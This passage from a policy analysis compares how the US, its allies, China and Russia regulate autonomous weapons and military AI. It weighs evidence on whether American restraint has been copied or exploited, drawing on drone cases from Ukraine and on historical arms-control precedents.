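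The NATO principles contain less than the directive. A member that builds the tank-hunting drone promises to define how it will be used, test the drone and provide a way to deal with unintended behaviour. The member doesn't promise that the drone will turn back at the edge of its search area, or that a senior official will approve it.

NATO kept the six principles when it revised its strategy in 2024. It also aimed to create an alliance-wide system for testing AI, using a network of test centres, and a recommended baseline for testing and certification. Allies could eventually use these to judge whether four months of decoy trials are as good as six, but so far they are only aims and don't specify a number of trials.

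### Britain wrote its own rules

British policy sounds stricter than the American directive, which does not ban any category of weapon. The Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and the UK Government told the UN in 2024 that it still had none.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because Britain defines "fully autonomous" more narrowly than the Pentagon defines "autonomous". The Pentagon counts any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself as autonomous. Britain considers such a weapon unacceptable if it operates without context-appropriate human involvement, which an officer can provide by setting limits in advance. Suppose an officer sends the tank-hunting drone to search a five-kilometre square for 30 minutes. The Pentagon would call the drone autonomous and require senior review. The British ministry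 could decide that the officer's limits were enough human involvement, and that the drone was therefore not fully autonomous. Britain could then field the same drone that the American rules permit, despite its own ban on fully autonomous weapons.

In their initial reaction, Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, members of the UK campaign against such weapons welcomed the government's recognition that there was a line to draw but complained about the lack of detail.

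Britain later rejected a definition very close to the one in the American directive. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee recommended that the government call a weapon fully autonomous if, after activation, it could use lethal force against targets it had found and chosen itself, "without further intervention by an operator". Ministers refused in the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). They feared that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, and that a definition based on what a weapon could do would cover weapons whose users had switched off the autonomous functions. The academic Tom Watts had also told the committee, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, that the directive was not an exact template for Britain because the two defence ministries work so differently.

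JSP 936 differs from the directive in procedure too. Each use of AI gets a risk rating, from minor to critical:

- For minor and moderate risks, the part of the ministry that runs the project can approve it.
- Major risks go to a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the ministry's investment committee.
- Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.

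The rating depends on the risk that remains when safeguards work as intended, so if a team is too confident about its safeguards, its drone could miss senior review. The American procedure is cruder, but an autonomous weapon that attacks still needs senior review even if its test report is optimistic.

JSP 936 is demanding in other ways. If a system poses unacceptable ethical risks, the ministry must halt its development or use until staff can manage them. The heads of the ministry's main organisations must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence. JSP 936 also requires measures to constrain a system's behaviour, such as limits on area, time or function. These limits resemble those in the 2023 directive, though engineers could easily have arrived at them independently.

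Britain would probably have adopted something like this anyway. The government says its commitment to human control comes from its obligations under international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges Britain to check whether new weapons are lawful, and the United States has never joined that protocol. The 2022 policy doesn't cite the directive. American ideas could have reached London informally through a member of the ministry's AI ethics panel who was an exchange officer at the Pentagon's AI centre, but that panel played no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

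British officials also don't seem to expect reciprocity. In the 2022 policy they hoped to set a positive example, but by 2024 they wrote that potential adversaries had made no similar commitments and were unlikely to be as responsible. In June 2025 an MP quoted the government's own defence review as saying that competitors were unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards, according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The minister agreed about the danger and replied that Britain would keep to its legal obligations and values. This is not a tit-for-tat policy, because Britain keeps its rules without expecting its rivals to match them.

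### Japan used the Pentagon's tools

Japan has gone furthest in using American material. When its Ministry of Defense issued its guideline in June 2025, it reprinted all ten measures of the Political Declaration and described the declaration as American-led. The ministry's summary of the guideline says that research on AI-equipped weapons needs to be consistent with the declaration (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2025).

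The procedure would work like this for the tank-hunting drone:

1. Officials ask whether the AI affects a destructive function. If it only scheduled the drone's maintenance, the project would be low-risk and staff would assess it themselves.
2. Because the AI helps to choose targets, a panel that includes legal experts reviews the concept before the project begins. It checks that the drone can distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and that it won't operate completely without human involvement.
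3. If the concept fails, the ministry cancels the project.
4. If it passes, the drone counts as high-risk. AI specialists inside the ministry then review it before key stages such as design approval, testing and operational use, and consult outsiders if necessary.

This starts earlier than the American senior review. It also covers high-risk systems that the directive would exempt as semi-autonomous.

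The ministry borrowed practical methods as well as principles. An appendix shows how to check a system with the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Pentagon published in 2023. One tool is a nine-question survey of how far users trust a system and understand its limits. Another is free software that detects when an AI is receiving data unlike the data it was trained on, as might happen if a drone trained on pictures of tanks in summer flew over snow. A government that only wanted to look responsible could copy a list of principles, and would have less reason to tell its engineers which software to run.

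The guideline's history of American policy covers the 2020 principles, a 2022 strategy and the declaration, but leaves out Directive 3000.09. But the guideline's phrase about an appropriate level of human judgment matches the directive's central requirement. Japanese officials could have taken it from the directive or from American diplomats, who had used it internationally for years.

Japan would probably have written some kind of guideline even without the United States. In 2024 it had already told the UN that it would not develop weapons whose use was unlawful, and it opposed lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. In the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), the minister said Japan needed to use more AI because of new ways of warfare and a rapidly shrinking population. The ministry also wanted defence companies to know what it would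 require of them. These motives explain why Japan wanted rules, but they don't explain why its rules resemble American ones so closely.

### Australia implements the declaration

Australia makes the most direct claim, stating that its March 2026 policy implements its commitments under the Political Declaration and the documents from the first two REAIM summits. By then the American-led meetings had stopped, and the United States had apparently lost interest in the declaration.

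Every military AI system must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official responsible for what the system does at its current stage. When the tank-hunting drone moves from the purchasing office to the army, one officer must document its risks and limits before handing it to the next. That documentation would help investigators after an accident.

The policy is much less specific about what a person must do before the drone attacks. It lists several "control models", from direct human oversight to teams of machines working together, and leaves the choice to the Accountable Officer.

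Australia's policy borrows less American wording than Japan's. It also draws on the Australian government's own AI policies of 2019 and 2024, and Article 36 obliges Australia, like Britain, to review its weapons. Some of the policy's content would therefore exist without the declaration. But Australia says explicitly that the policy carries out international commitments, which is a good reason to think the declaration influenced it.

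### France, Israel and South Korea

France had its own position by 2021. That year, CSET's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* compared allied policies and found that the Pentagon led in developing an ethical approach to military AI, but that France and Australia had already articulated views. A French military ethics committee also published an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons that year. According to the Japanese guideline, the French armed forces ministry stresses human judgment and opposes developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. The US directive permits such weapons after review, so France hasn't simply followed it.

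It is less clear whether Israel and South Korea have adopted comparable rules. Both belong to the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of American partners that also includes Britain, France, Australia and Japan. Project Ploughshares (2025), a Canadian peace research institute, reports that the group wants to set global standards for military AI. The institute expects the mostly Western group's norms to shape what other countries do. Membership gives American officials a way to spread their rules, but it doesn't show that Israel or South Korea has imposed them on its own forces.

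Israel's public account of its targeting software shows that an official description can leave the extent of human review in dispute. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, summarises the disagreement over Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call cited six unnamed intelligence officers who described heavy reliance on AI-generated target lists. Personnel reportedly approved recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that such systems helped human analysts without replacing them, and that the magazine's figures were baseless. Both accounts say that a person approves each target, but they differ on whether that person has enough time to consider the decision.

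### China's narrow definition

In December 2021, China set out its general position on regulating military AI in a paper submitted to a UN weapons conference. The paper called for weapons to stay under human control and for countries to manage AI according to its risks. But it was advice to all governments, and it did not set a testing standard for the Chinese military or name the officials who must approve a weapon.

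China was more precise in 2022, when it gave the UN talks on autonomous weapons a list of five features that make such a weapon unacceptable:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point during its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
- It learns by itself and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

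On the natural reading, a weapon has to have all five. The tank-hunting drone doesn't, because it looks for tanks and doesn't teach itself new skills. Hardly any useful weapon would qualify, since militaries have no use for a machine that attacks everything, including their own troops, and can't be stopped. In Kydd's model of trust, renouncing such a weapon would be too small a step to reassure anyone, because a hostile state would renounce it just as readily.

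The same Chinese paper says acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time. A drone that lost its radio link would fail that condition, yet it wouldn't have all five unacceptable features. China's position therefore leaves many of the most likely weapons in neither category, so it can decide later whether to accept them.

Chinese diplomats have since repeated their support for human control, in their 2025 submission to the UN and at the 2026 summit. These statements came after the United States first issued Directive 3000.09, but they don't use its language. American diplomats have long resisted "human control" as a legal standard and prefer "human judgment". China also has its own reason to keep people in charge, because the Communist Party insists on commanding the army, so it would probably have said much the same without the directive.

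The British government exaggerated, however, when it wrote that adversaries had made no similar commitments. China had already made a verbal commitment to human control, though it hadn't shown how that commitment would bind anyone in its military.

### Russia's concept

Russia comes closer than China to publishing a rule for its own forces. It submitted a "concept" to the UN talks for how its armed forces should develop and use weapons with AI. In it, Russia affirms that people remain responsible for such weapons. In statements to the talks, Russia has named several ways to keep control of a weapon, including limits on its targets, operating time and area, and the ability to switch it off.

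Those limits overlap with the directive's, but they are ordinary engineering precautions, and Russian officials don't present them as a response to American policy. Russia also wants each government to decide what form human control should take, so its position contains few commitments that outsiders could hold it to.

Russia rejects new international rules on autonomous weapons, including a binding treaty, and argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. In December 2023 it was one of four states to vote against a General Assembly resolution that asked the Secretary-General for a report on the subject. The United States also opposes a binding treaty, but it voted for the resolution.

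### What Biden and Xi agreed

The closest a major rival has come to matching such standards concerns nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly.

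In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the United States and China had made the statement about nuclear weapons for the first time. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the point, so it wasn't just an American interpretation. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines*, which compares the two accounts, found the American one otherwise much like the previous year's and singled out the nuclear sentence as the notable development.

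The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France, which also covered actions that inform a nuclear decision. A president who relied on an AI system's false warning of incoming missiles would still comply with the Lima statement, because he would be making the decision himself. The two leaders didn't define human control, set up inspections or agree on what would happen if either broke the commitment.

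It is also hard to say what the statement changed, because China might have kept human control whatever the Americans did. No leader has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, and Xi has stronger reasons than most to keep that decision for himself. The statement is useful because it gives each government some public evidence of what the other prefers, which helps in an assurance game even if neither has changed its plans.

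Biden left office two months later, and it is unclear whether President Trump and Xi have reaffirmed the statement. Neither the United States nor China supported the 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which would have been a chance to build on the statement. The Senate's draft ban on letting AI make a launch decision would bind only the United States.

### Which cases pass

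| Case | Later than the American text? | American wording? | Credits an American text? | Likely anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | Yes | Yes, closely | Only "Allied approaches" | Some principles, but not these words |
| Britain | Later than the 2012 directive | Very little | Not in the 2022 policy | Probably |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes, several | Some rules, but not these methods |
| Australia | Yes | Some | Yes, the declaration | Partly |
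| France | Later than the 2012 directive | Little sign of it | Unclear | Probably |
| China | Later than the 2012 directive | No | No | Probably |
| Russia | Later than the 2012 directive | No | No | Probably |
| Biden and Xi | Later than the 2022 nuclear promise | In part | Not applicable to a joint statement | Probably |

Japan is the clearest case of adopting rules comparable to the American ones. NATO qualifies on the text of its principles and Australia on its stated purpose, although both would probably have had some rules without American help. Britain does not qualify, mainly because it considered something close to the American definition and rejected it. China and Russia meet only the criterion of timing, which is very weak evidence. The Lima statement is at best a partial match.

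Where other states have adopted comparable rules, those rules all match the AI principles or the declaration. The directive has had much less visible influence, apart from its phrase about human judgment. This makes sense because American officials wrote the declaration for other governments and the directive for the Pentagon.

None of the three clear successes is a case of reciprocity either, since all involve allies. They support the idea that a published text can spread to governments that already want a rule and want to work with the country that wrote it. They provide very little evidence about whether American restraint reassures Beijing.

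### From paper to practice

There is little evidence that these rules have changed any weapon. Britain has done the most to show that its procedure exists. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that by 2025 each major organisation in the ministry had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, as JSP 936 required. That is progress on staffing, but it doesn't show whether any of these officers has stopped a project. JSP 936's cover note calls the document in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished.

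Japan's procedure has two obvious weaknesses. According to the Japan Times, ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, and they depend on companies to disclose data that the companies may regard as intellectual property. If the maker of the tank-hunting drone won't reveal which pictures it used for training, the reviewers may not discover that none of them showed snow. A cancelled project, or a drone sent back for more tests, would be better evidence that the ministry enforces its guideline than the guideline itself.

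Australia's March 2026 policy gives commanders principles but no operational standard, and military doctrine has yet to fill the gap. An article in The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI has recommended. In practice, the article argues, Australian commanders in a coalition work to whatever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool.

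If so, American practice may influence allies more than American documents do. Allies would inherit an American tool's safeguards, along with any faults left because the Pentagon rushed it into service. Allies also feel pressure to keep pace. In September 2026, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), the Japanese ministry studied how American forces had used AI to select targets and speed up decisions in the war with Iran. The ministry wanted to keep people involved, but an official warned that it would be difficult to cooperate with the United States if Japan's forces couldn't keep up.

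## Have rivals exploited the restraint?

There is no public case in which a rival clearly exploited American restraint on autonomous weapons. Such a case would have to meet three conditions:

1. The American standard delayed or stopped a weapon that the United States would otherwise have had.
2. A rival fielded a comparable weapon by skipping the safeguard.
3. The rival gained a military advantage from doing so, even after its own failures and accidents.

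Each condition could hold without the others. For example, a rival might skip its decoy trials, and its drones might then attack its own tanks.

### Did the directive hold back an American weapon?

There is no public record of officials refusing or delaying any weapon under Directive 3000.09. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the directive's senior review, DefenseScoop reports. The review therefore can't have directly delayed any weapon in the directive's first six years.

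Much less is known about the years since the 2023 revision. In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop that the department had started the new process but the details were classified. That November, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Officials may therefore have refused or delayed a weapon in secret.

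The directive could also hold back a weapon that nobody submits for review. Horowitz argued in May 2025 that myths about the directive, such as the belief that it bans autonomous weapons, were creating "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to them. An engineer who thinks the tank-hunting drone is illegal won't propose it. The review's reputation may also discourage developers. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the review "incredibly rigorous".

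This is the best evidence that the directive has done the United States some harm, and it comes from someone who generally defends the policy. But Horowitz doesn't name a weapon that the myths prevented. He also argues that the real requirements are not an undue burden, because any weapon should have to work and be lawful. If he is right, the Pentagon could remove most of the harm by explaining its policy better, without cutting any tests. The 2023 revision may already have helped. Michael Klare told Breaking Defense that it was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light".

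The directive evidently didn't stop the navy from using autonomy to defend its ships. Phalanx guns, which are exempt from the senior review, have protected American ships from Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Any military disadvantage from the directive is more likely to involve offensive weapons.

### What slowed Replicator?

The Replicator programme is a useful test because it had a target and a deadline, and its leaders later described the obstacles they faced. Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023, seven months after she approved the revised directive. The Pentagon planned to field thousands of uncrewed craft within two years, all cheap enough to lose in battle. Hicks wanted them to offset China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

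The Replicator programme seems to have missed its target. *DOD Replicator Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites a former defence official who said the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the deadline. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that T.S. Allen, a former director of the programme, also spoke of "hundreds" of deliveries by the time he left in early summer 2025, and suggested that thousands more were on contract.

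Even 999 drones would be few by the standards of the war in Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that Ukraine has used as many as 10,000 cheap uncrewed systems a month, a rate at which 999 would last about three days.

The fullest account of the delays comes from Hicks and Sherman, in *Move Fast and Scale*, an insider history that Hicks published with her former speechwriter in June 2026. Responsible Statecraft adds technical problems that the Wall Street Journal uncovered. The main obstacles were:

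| Obstacle | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late budget | Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late |
| No new budget | For 2025, Congress largely froze spending at the previous year's levels |
| Secrecy | The office coordinating Replicator had no authority to classify information, so another office had to write the secrecy rules |
| Suppliers' security | Some companies had to improve their cyber defences before the Pentagon would name them |
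| Production | High winds and wildfires in California interrupted work at the maker of the Switchblade 600 |
| Technology | Some systems had glitches or didn't work well together |

Some of these obstacles delayed announcements more than deliveries. Hicks and Sherman say they don't know whether the programme missed its goal or, if it did, why. When they left office in January 2025, they thought it was on track.

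Hicks and Sherman never mention Directive 3000.09 as an obstacle, but they include testers among the many officials who could each block a programme but not approve it alone. Ordinary testing may therefore have taken some time. To speed this up, Hicks had the offices work in parallel, which can save months without removing a test.

Hicks was responsible for both the directive and Replicator, so she had a reason not to blame the directive for Replicator's problems. The Congressional Research Service had no such stake, but it also mentions the directive only when asking whether Replicator would comply with American ethical commitments, and it doesn't list the senior review among the causes of delay.

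Hicks and Sherman also say the military's reluctance to buy drones began before the directive existed. Robert Gates, who left office as defence secretary in 2011, had struggled to persuade air force leaders that Predator and Reaper drones were important to their future. The directive can't have caused that reluctance, though it may have added to it later.

American drone plans grew quickly once more money and political support became available. A July 2025 budget law included $500 million, apparently for Replicator's mission. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the law put between $4 billion and $8 billion in total into expanding the same sorts of systems. In November 2025, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll announced plans to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. The 2023 directive was in force throughout, and the White House didn't order a rewrite until June 2026. The directive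 is therefore unlikely to have been the main obstacle to buying drones.

Replicator is weaker evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. Hicks said its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. The programme's known purchases include the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600, whose operators reportedly choose or approve the targets, so both may be exempt from senior review. Money and production clearly limited the supply of cheap drones, but approval for a drone that hunted tanks by itself might still have taken months.

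### How autonomous is Russia's V2U?

Russia's V2U attack drone is the best-documented candidate for a weapon that a rival has fielded without a comparable safeguard. Russia was using it by February 2025, according to Just Security. That June, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of its components. From this analysis and later reports, a mission would go roughly like this:

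1. Before launch, the crew loads photographs of the terrain and images of valuable targets, such as tanks, rocket launchers and air defences.
2. In flight, the drone compares the view from its camera with the terrain photographs to work out where it is. A laser rangefinder may help by tracking changes in the height of the ground.
3. As far as 60 kilometres behind the front line, the drone looks for objects that match the target images.
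4. It crashes into a target. An operator can take manual control through a mobile-phone connection, for which the drone carries a Ukrainian SIM card.

If the drone picks the target itself in step 3 and attacks without waiting for approval, it is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Ukrainian intelligence says the drone can search for and select targets autonomously (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

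The published evidence is mostly about hardware. The drone contains a camera and a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module that can run AI software. Calibre Defence says this combination could let the drone recognise and attack Ukrainian forces if the software were good enough, but cautions that there is probably a lot of nuance. The parts don't show how well the software recognises a tank, or whether Russian crews let it attack without their approval.

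Operators can also fly the V2U manually through its camera, according to UNITED24 Media. A crew might therefore let the software navigate to a target area and then take over for the attack. In that case the drone would be semi-autonomous in use, as the Altius reportedly is.

Ukraine's intelligence agency has examined wreckage that few others have seen, so its account deserves some weight. But Ukraine wants to stop foreign parts from reaching Russia, which gives it a reason to emphasise the most alarming interpretation. The evidence that the V2U can navigate by itself is fairly good. It can plausibly choose its own targets too, but there is little public evidence of how often it does so without a person's approval.

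Evidence about other Russian weapons relies even more heavily on the same Nvidia module. A Ukrainian official claimed that the MS001, a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed drone, identifies targets by itself. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells the modules to students, developers and startups, and that they are not designed for military use. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence reported finding one of the modules in a new cruise missile, the C-71. OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the missile uses AI. The missile may well use AI, but perhaps only to compare the ground below with a stored map. If it does only that and then strikes coordinates chosen by an officer, it is not an autonomous weapon.

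Even proof that the V2U selects its own targets wouldn't show that Russia had skipped a safeguard. The directive would allow the United States to field a similar drone after testing and review. Russia has published no testing records for the V2U, so it may have tested the drone extensively or not at all.

### China's advantage in numbers

The public case that China has exploited American restraint is weaker still. Hicks described the Chinese military's advantage as mass, meaning "more ships, more missiles, more forces", and China doesn't need careless weapon reviews to gain that advantage.

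China also leads in making small drones. Hicks and Sherman write that DJI, a state-supported Chinese company, had nearly monopolized the commercial market for small aerial drones and many of their parts. This left the American military trying to avoid Chinese suppliers for equipment its troops needed. The lead matters in a war, and it may also help Russia, since most of the V2U's components come from China. But the lead comes from commercial manufacturing, and DJI would probably have had it even if the Pentagon had never issued a directive on autonomous weapons.

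It is unclear whether China has fielded an attack drone that chooses its own targets. Bajak reported that many countries were working on drone swarms, but a research programme doesn't show that a military has deployed anything, let alone skipped tests to do so.

Chinese state television presented the United States as racing ahead. Days after Hicks announced Replicator, it broadcast a programme about the Pentagon's plan "against China", and a year later it showed another about Replicator's supposed conspiracy. Other Chinese commentators dismissed Replicator as a fantasy. Television propaganda is a poor guide to what Chinese generals believe, but if they see the United States as rushing, they probably aren't planning around its restraint, and the directive hasn't reassured them either.

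### Has anyone gained in combat?

To show that Russia gained from the V2U's autonomy, someone would have to compare it with piloted drones under the same conditions, counting hits on real targets, attacks on decoys and civilians, and losses on the user's own side. No such figures appear to be public. An analyst quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* only predicted that the drone would be effective against a range of valuable targets.

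An invented example shows why hits alone are not enough:

| Out of 100 drones launched | Piloted | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to jamming | 70 | 0 |
| Hit an enemy vehicle | 20 | 25 |
| Hit one of their own side's vehicles | 0 | 5 |
| Missed, or hit a decoy | 10 | 70 |

The autonomous drones hit more enemy vehicles, but they also hit five friendly ones. If losing a vehicle counts as much as destroying one, both sets of drones have a net gain of 20. If better testing cut the autonomous drones' hits on friendly vehicles to one, their net gain would rise to 24. In this example, an army that skipped the tests would save time but lose part of the advantage that autonomy could have given it.

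Friendly fire is a real danger in this war because both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone that matches pictures of tanks could attack its own side's. The danger to Russian tanks is lower 60 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines, where there are few of them. A commander can therefore reduce the risk by choosing where to send the drone, even if its software is poor.

Even a large Russian gain would be an advantage over Ukraine, which the Pentagon's directive doesn't bind. American restraint could have contributed to that gain if the directive had kept a useful weapon from Ukraine, but there is no public evidence that it did.

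The more serious worry is that Russia is learning from real battles how its software copes with jamming, bad weather and camouflage, and could use that experience in a later war against American troops who lacked an equivalent weapon. However, much of this experience would come from fighting the current war rather than from skipping tests. The United States could also gain some of it by studying the same battles.

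The evidence from Ukraine is not enough to determine whether the payoff for haste against a careful opponent is 3, as in the assurance game, or 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma. It does suggest that anyone who sets the payoff at 5 is relying on assumptions about how well the weapons work.

### Jamming as an alternative explanation

Both sides in Ukraine try to jam the radio links that drones depend on, and jamming is unlikely to stop a drone that needs no link. This gives Russia a strong reason to automate its drones regardless of American policy. The V2U's design fits this explanation. The drone has only one satellite-navigation module, and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* interprets this as a sign that Russia has largely given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming.

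Ukraine has moved in the same direction. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, it used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators still selected the final groups of targets, but that a drone that lost its radio signal could adjust its route, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate by itself. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes Russia and Ukraine as in a race to automate targeting, drone coordination and battlefield analysis.

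If jamming is the main cause, the pattern should look different from one in which American restraint creates an opening:

| Question | If jamming is the cause | If American restraint is the cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who automates? | Both sides in a jammed war | Mainly rivals of the United States | Both Russia and Ukraine |
| What do they automate first? | Whatever fails when the signal does | Whatever American forces lack | Navigation has the best evidence |
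| When? | As jamming gets worse | After the United States restrains itself | The V2U appeared over 12 years after the directive |

The pattern fits jamming much better than exploitation. Ukraine is especially informative because it automated even though it is an American partner with no interest in exploiting American restraint. But the comparison covers only one war and can't show what China would do in peacetime. Russia could also have automated because of jamming and still have exploited the lack of an American equivalent.

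The war has in turn influenced American policy. Horowitz writes that it showed the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted drones, and that this was one reason the directive was updated in 2023. He adds that American forces are preparing to fight without reliable communications in a possible Indo-Pacific war. The Pentagon would therefore want more autonomy even if no rival had ignored its safety rules.

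### The White House's claim

In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House charged that competitors neglect human oversight and civil liberties, and complained that "undue bureaucracy" had slowed American adoption of AI. Together these claims amount to a version of the exploitation argument, but the White House didn't name an American programme that had suffered.

The claim about bureaucracy has some support. Hicks and Sherman, who served under President Biden, also complain about slow approvals and years of coordination between offices. But most of the obstacles they describe had nothing to do with the safety of autonomous weapons. For example, late budgets delay drones regardless of how carefully they were tested, and weakening Directive 3000.09 would not fix that.

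The claim that competitors lack oversight may be true of Russia. Russian crews show little regard for oversight if they send the V2U to attack whatever it recognises without proper testing or a person's judgment about the area, but the public evidence does not settle whether they do. The evidence for China is weaker, and the memorandum's mention of civil liberties suggests that the White House was thinking of surveillance as well as weapons.

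The White House wants AI to ensure that the United States "continues to maintain technical overmatch" against its adversaries, which implies that the country still has the lead. The White House may be right that the lead is shrinking, and it may have classified evidence. But it has publicly warned about how rivals behave without providing evidence that American restraint gave them an advantage.

### Would the public still support restraint?

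A rival's weapons could also undermine restraint by changing what voters will accept. Horowitz tested this in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), using two survey experiments with Americans. Earlier researchers had found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons, but they had asked about them without any context. Horowitz varied the circumstances and found that people were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when they feared that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops.

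These results matter for Fearon's idea of tying hands, which depends on voters punishing a broken promise. A president might promise never to build a tank-hunting drone that selects its own targets. If voters change their minds once Russia has one, the president can break the promise without losing much support. A rival that foresees this will trust the promise less from the start.

Fear of a rival's weapons could weaken support for restraint even if the fear were mistaken. Voters who hear that the V2U hunts for targets by itself are unlikely to ask whether the evidence comes from its software or from a chip. An official statement that competitors ignore human oversight could therefore do the same, even if it is inaccurate.

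The experiments are better evidence about bans than about the Pentagon's directive, though. The directive already allows the United States to develop autonomous weapons, so voters can support developing them without wanting to abandon it. Someone who wants an American equivalent of the V2U may still want it to pass decoy trials, particularly if American troops will be fighting nearby. Researchers could test this more directly by telling some participants that a rival had fielded an untested drone, telling others that it had fielded a tested one, and asking both groups how many months of trials the American version should have.

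## What happened when states restrained other weapons first?

States have restrained biological weapons, nuclear weapons, anti-satellite missiles and landmines before their rivals agreed to do the same. These cases are older than military AI policy, and some information that was secret at the time is now public.

### Biological weapons: a treaty and a secret programme

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced all biological weapons that kill or incapacitate. He attached no conditions and limited future American work to defence, such as immunisation. The programme he ended was advanced. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a laboratory in Maryland, a test site in Utah and an Arkansas factory that loaded biological agents into bombs and spray tanks.

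The United States let outsiders see some of the dismantling. It began destroying its stocks in July 1971. The press covered the work widely, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted facility.

Soviet diplomats responded fairly quickly. Moscow had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but by August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that it might change its mind. A year later the two governments published identical drafts of a treaty on biological weapons alone. Countries began signing the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement.

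Despite the diplomats' promises, the Soviet military expanded a secret biological weapons programme during the 1970s, part of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't acknowledge the programme until 1992. The convention had no inspection system that might have exposed the programme.

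Historians still disagree about why Nixon gave up biological weapons. His science advisers had told him that the weapons were slow, unreliable and of little use in battle. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, doubts that a 1968 accident that killed 3,000 sheep prompted the decision, because the accident involved nerve gas, a chemical weapon. It considers it more plausible that American planners feared hostile developing countries would acquire a cheap "poor man's atomic bomb". If so, reassuring Moscow was not the main purpose.

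It is also unclear whether anything could have reassured the Soviet military. Bidgood and Revill cite an interview in which Sergei Rogov, who directed a Russian institute for American studies, said the military would not have believed American assurances no matter what Washington did to prove them. Some Russian scholars still maintain that American weapons research continued after 1969.

The Soviet Union clearly cheated, but it is less clear that it exploited Nixon's restraint. It already had advanced biological weapons in the late 1960s and might have kept them whatever he did. The United States also lost little when the Soviets cheated, because it kept its nuclear arsenal and had given up a weapon that its own National Security Council thought had little value for retaliation. A state whose decoy trials barely delay its drones would likewise lose little if a rival skipped such trials.

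### The first halt in nuclear testing

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain continued. It had just finished a series of tests, and the other two were about to begin theirs. Both went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. All three then stopped in early November, as talks on a test ban began.

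The halt lasted almost three years without a treaty. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and it carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test.

Historians disagree about how much the Berlin crisis, French tests that had begun in 1960 and pressure from Soviet weapons designers each contributed to the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing. But a large test series takes more than a few days to organise, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while it still observed the halt. A rival may miss such preparations even though it can detect the explosions.

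### The moratorium that Washington didn't match

On 28 July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to President Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States also stopped. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt, but Gorbachev extended it several times, and it lasted about 19 months.

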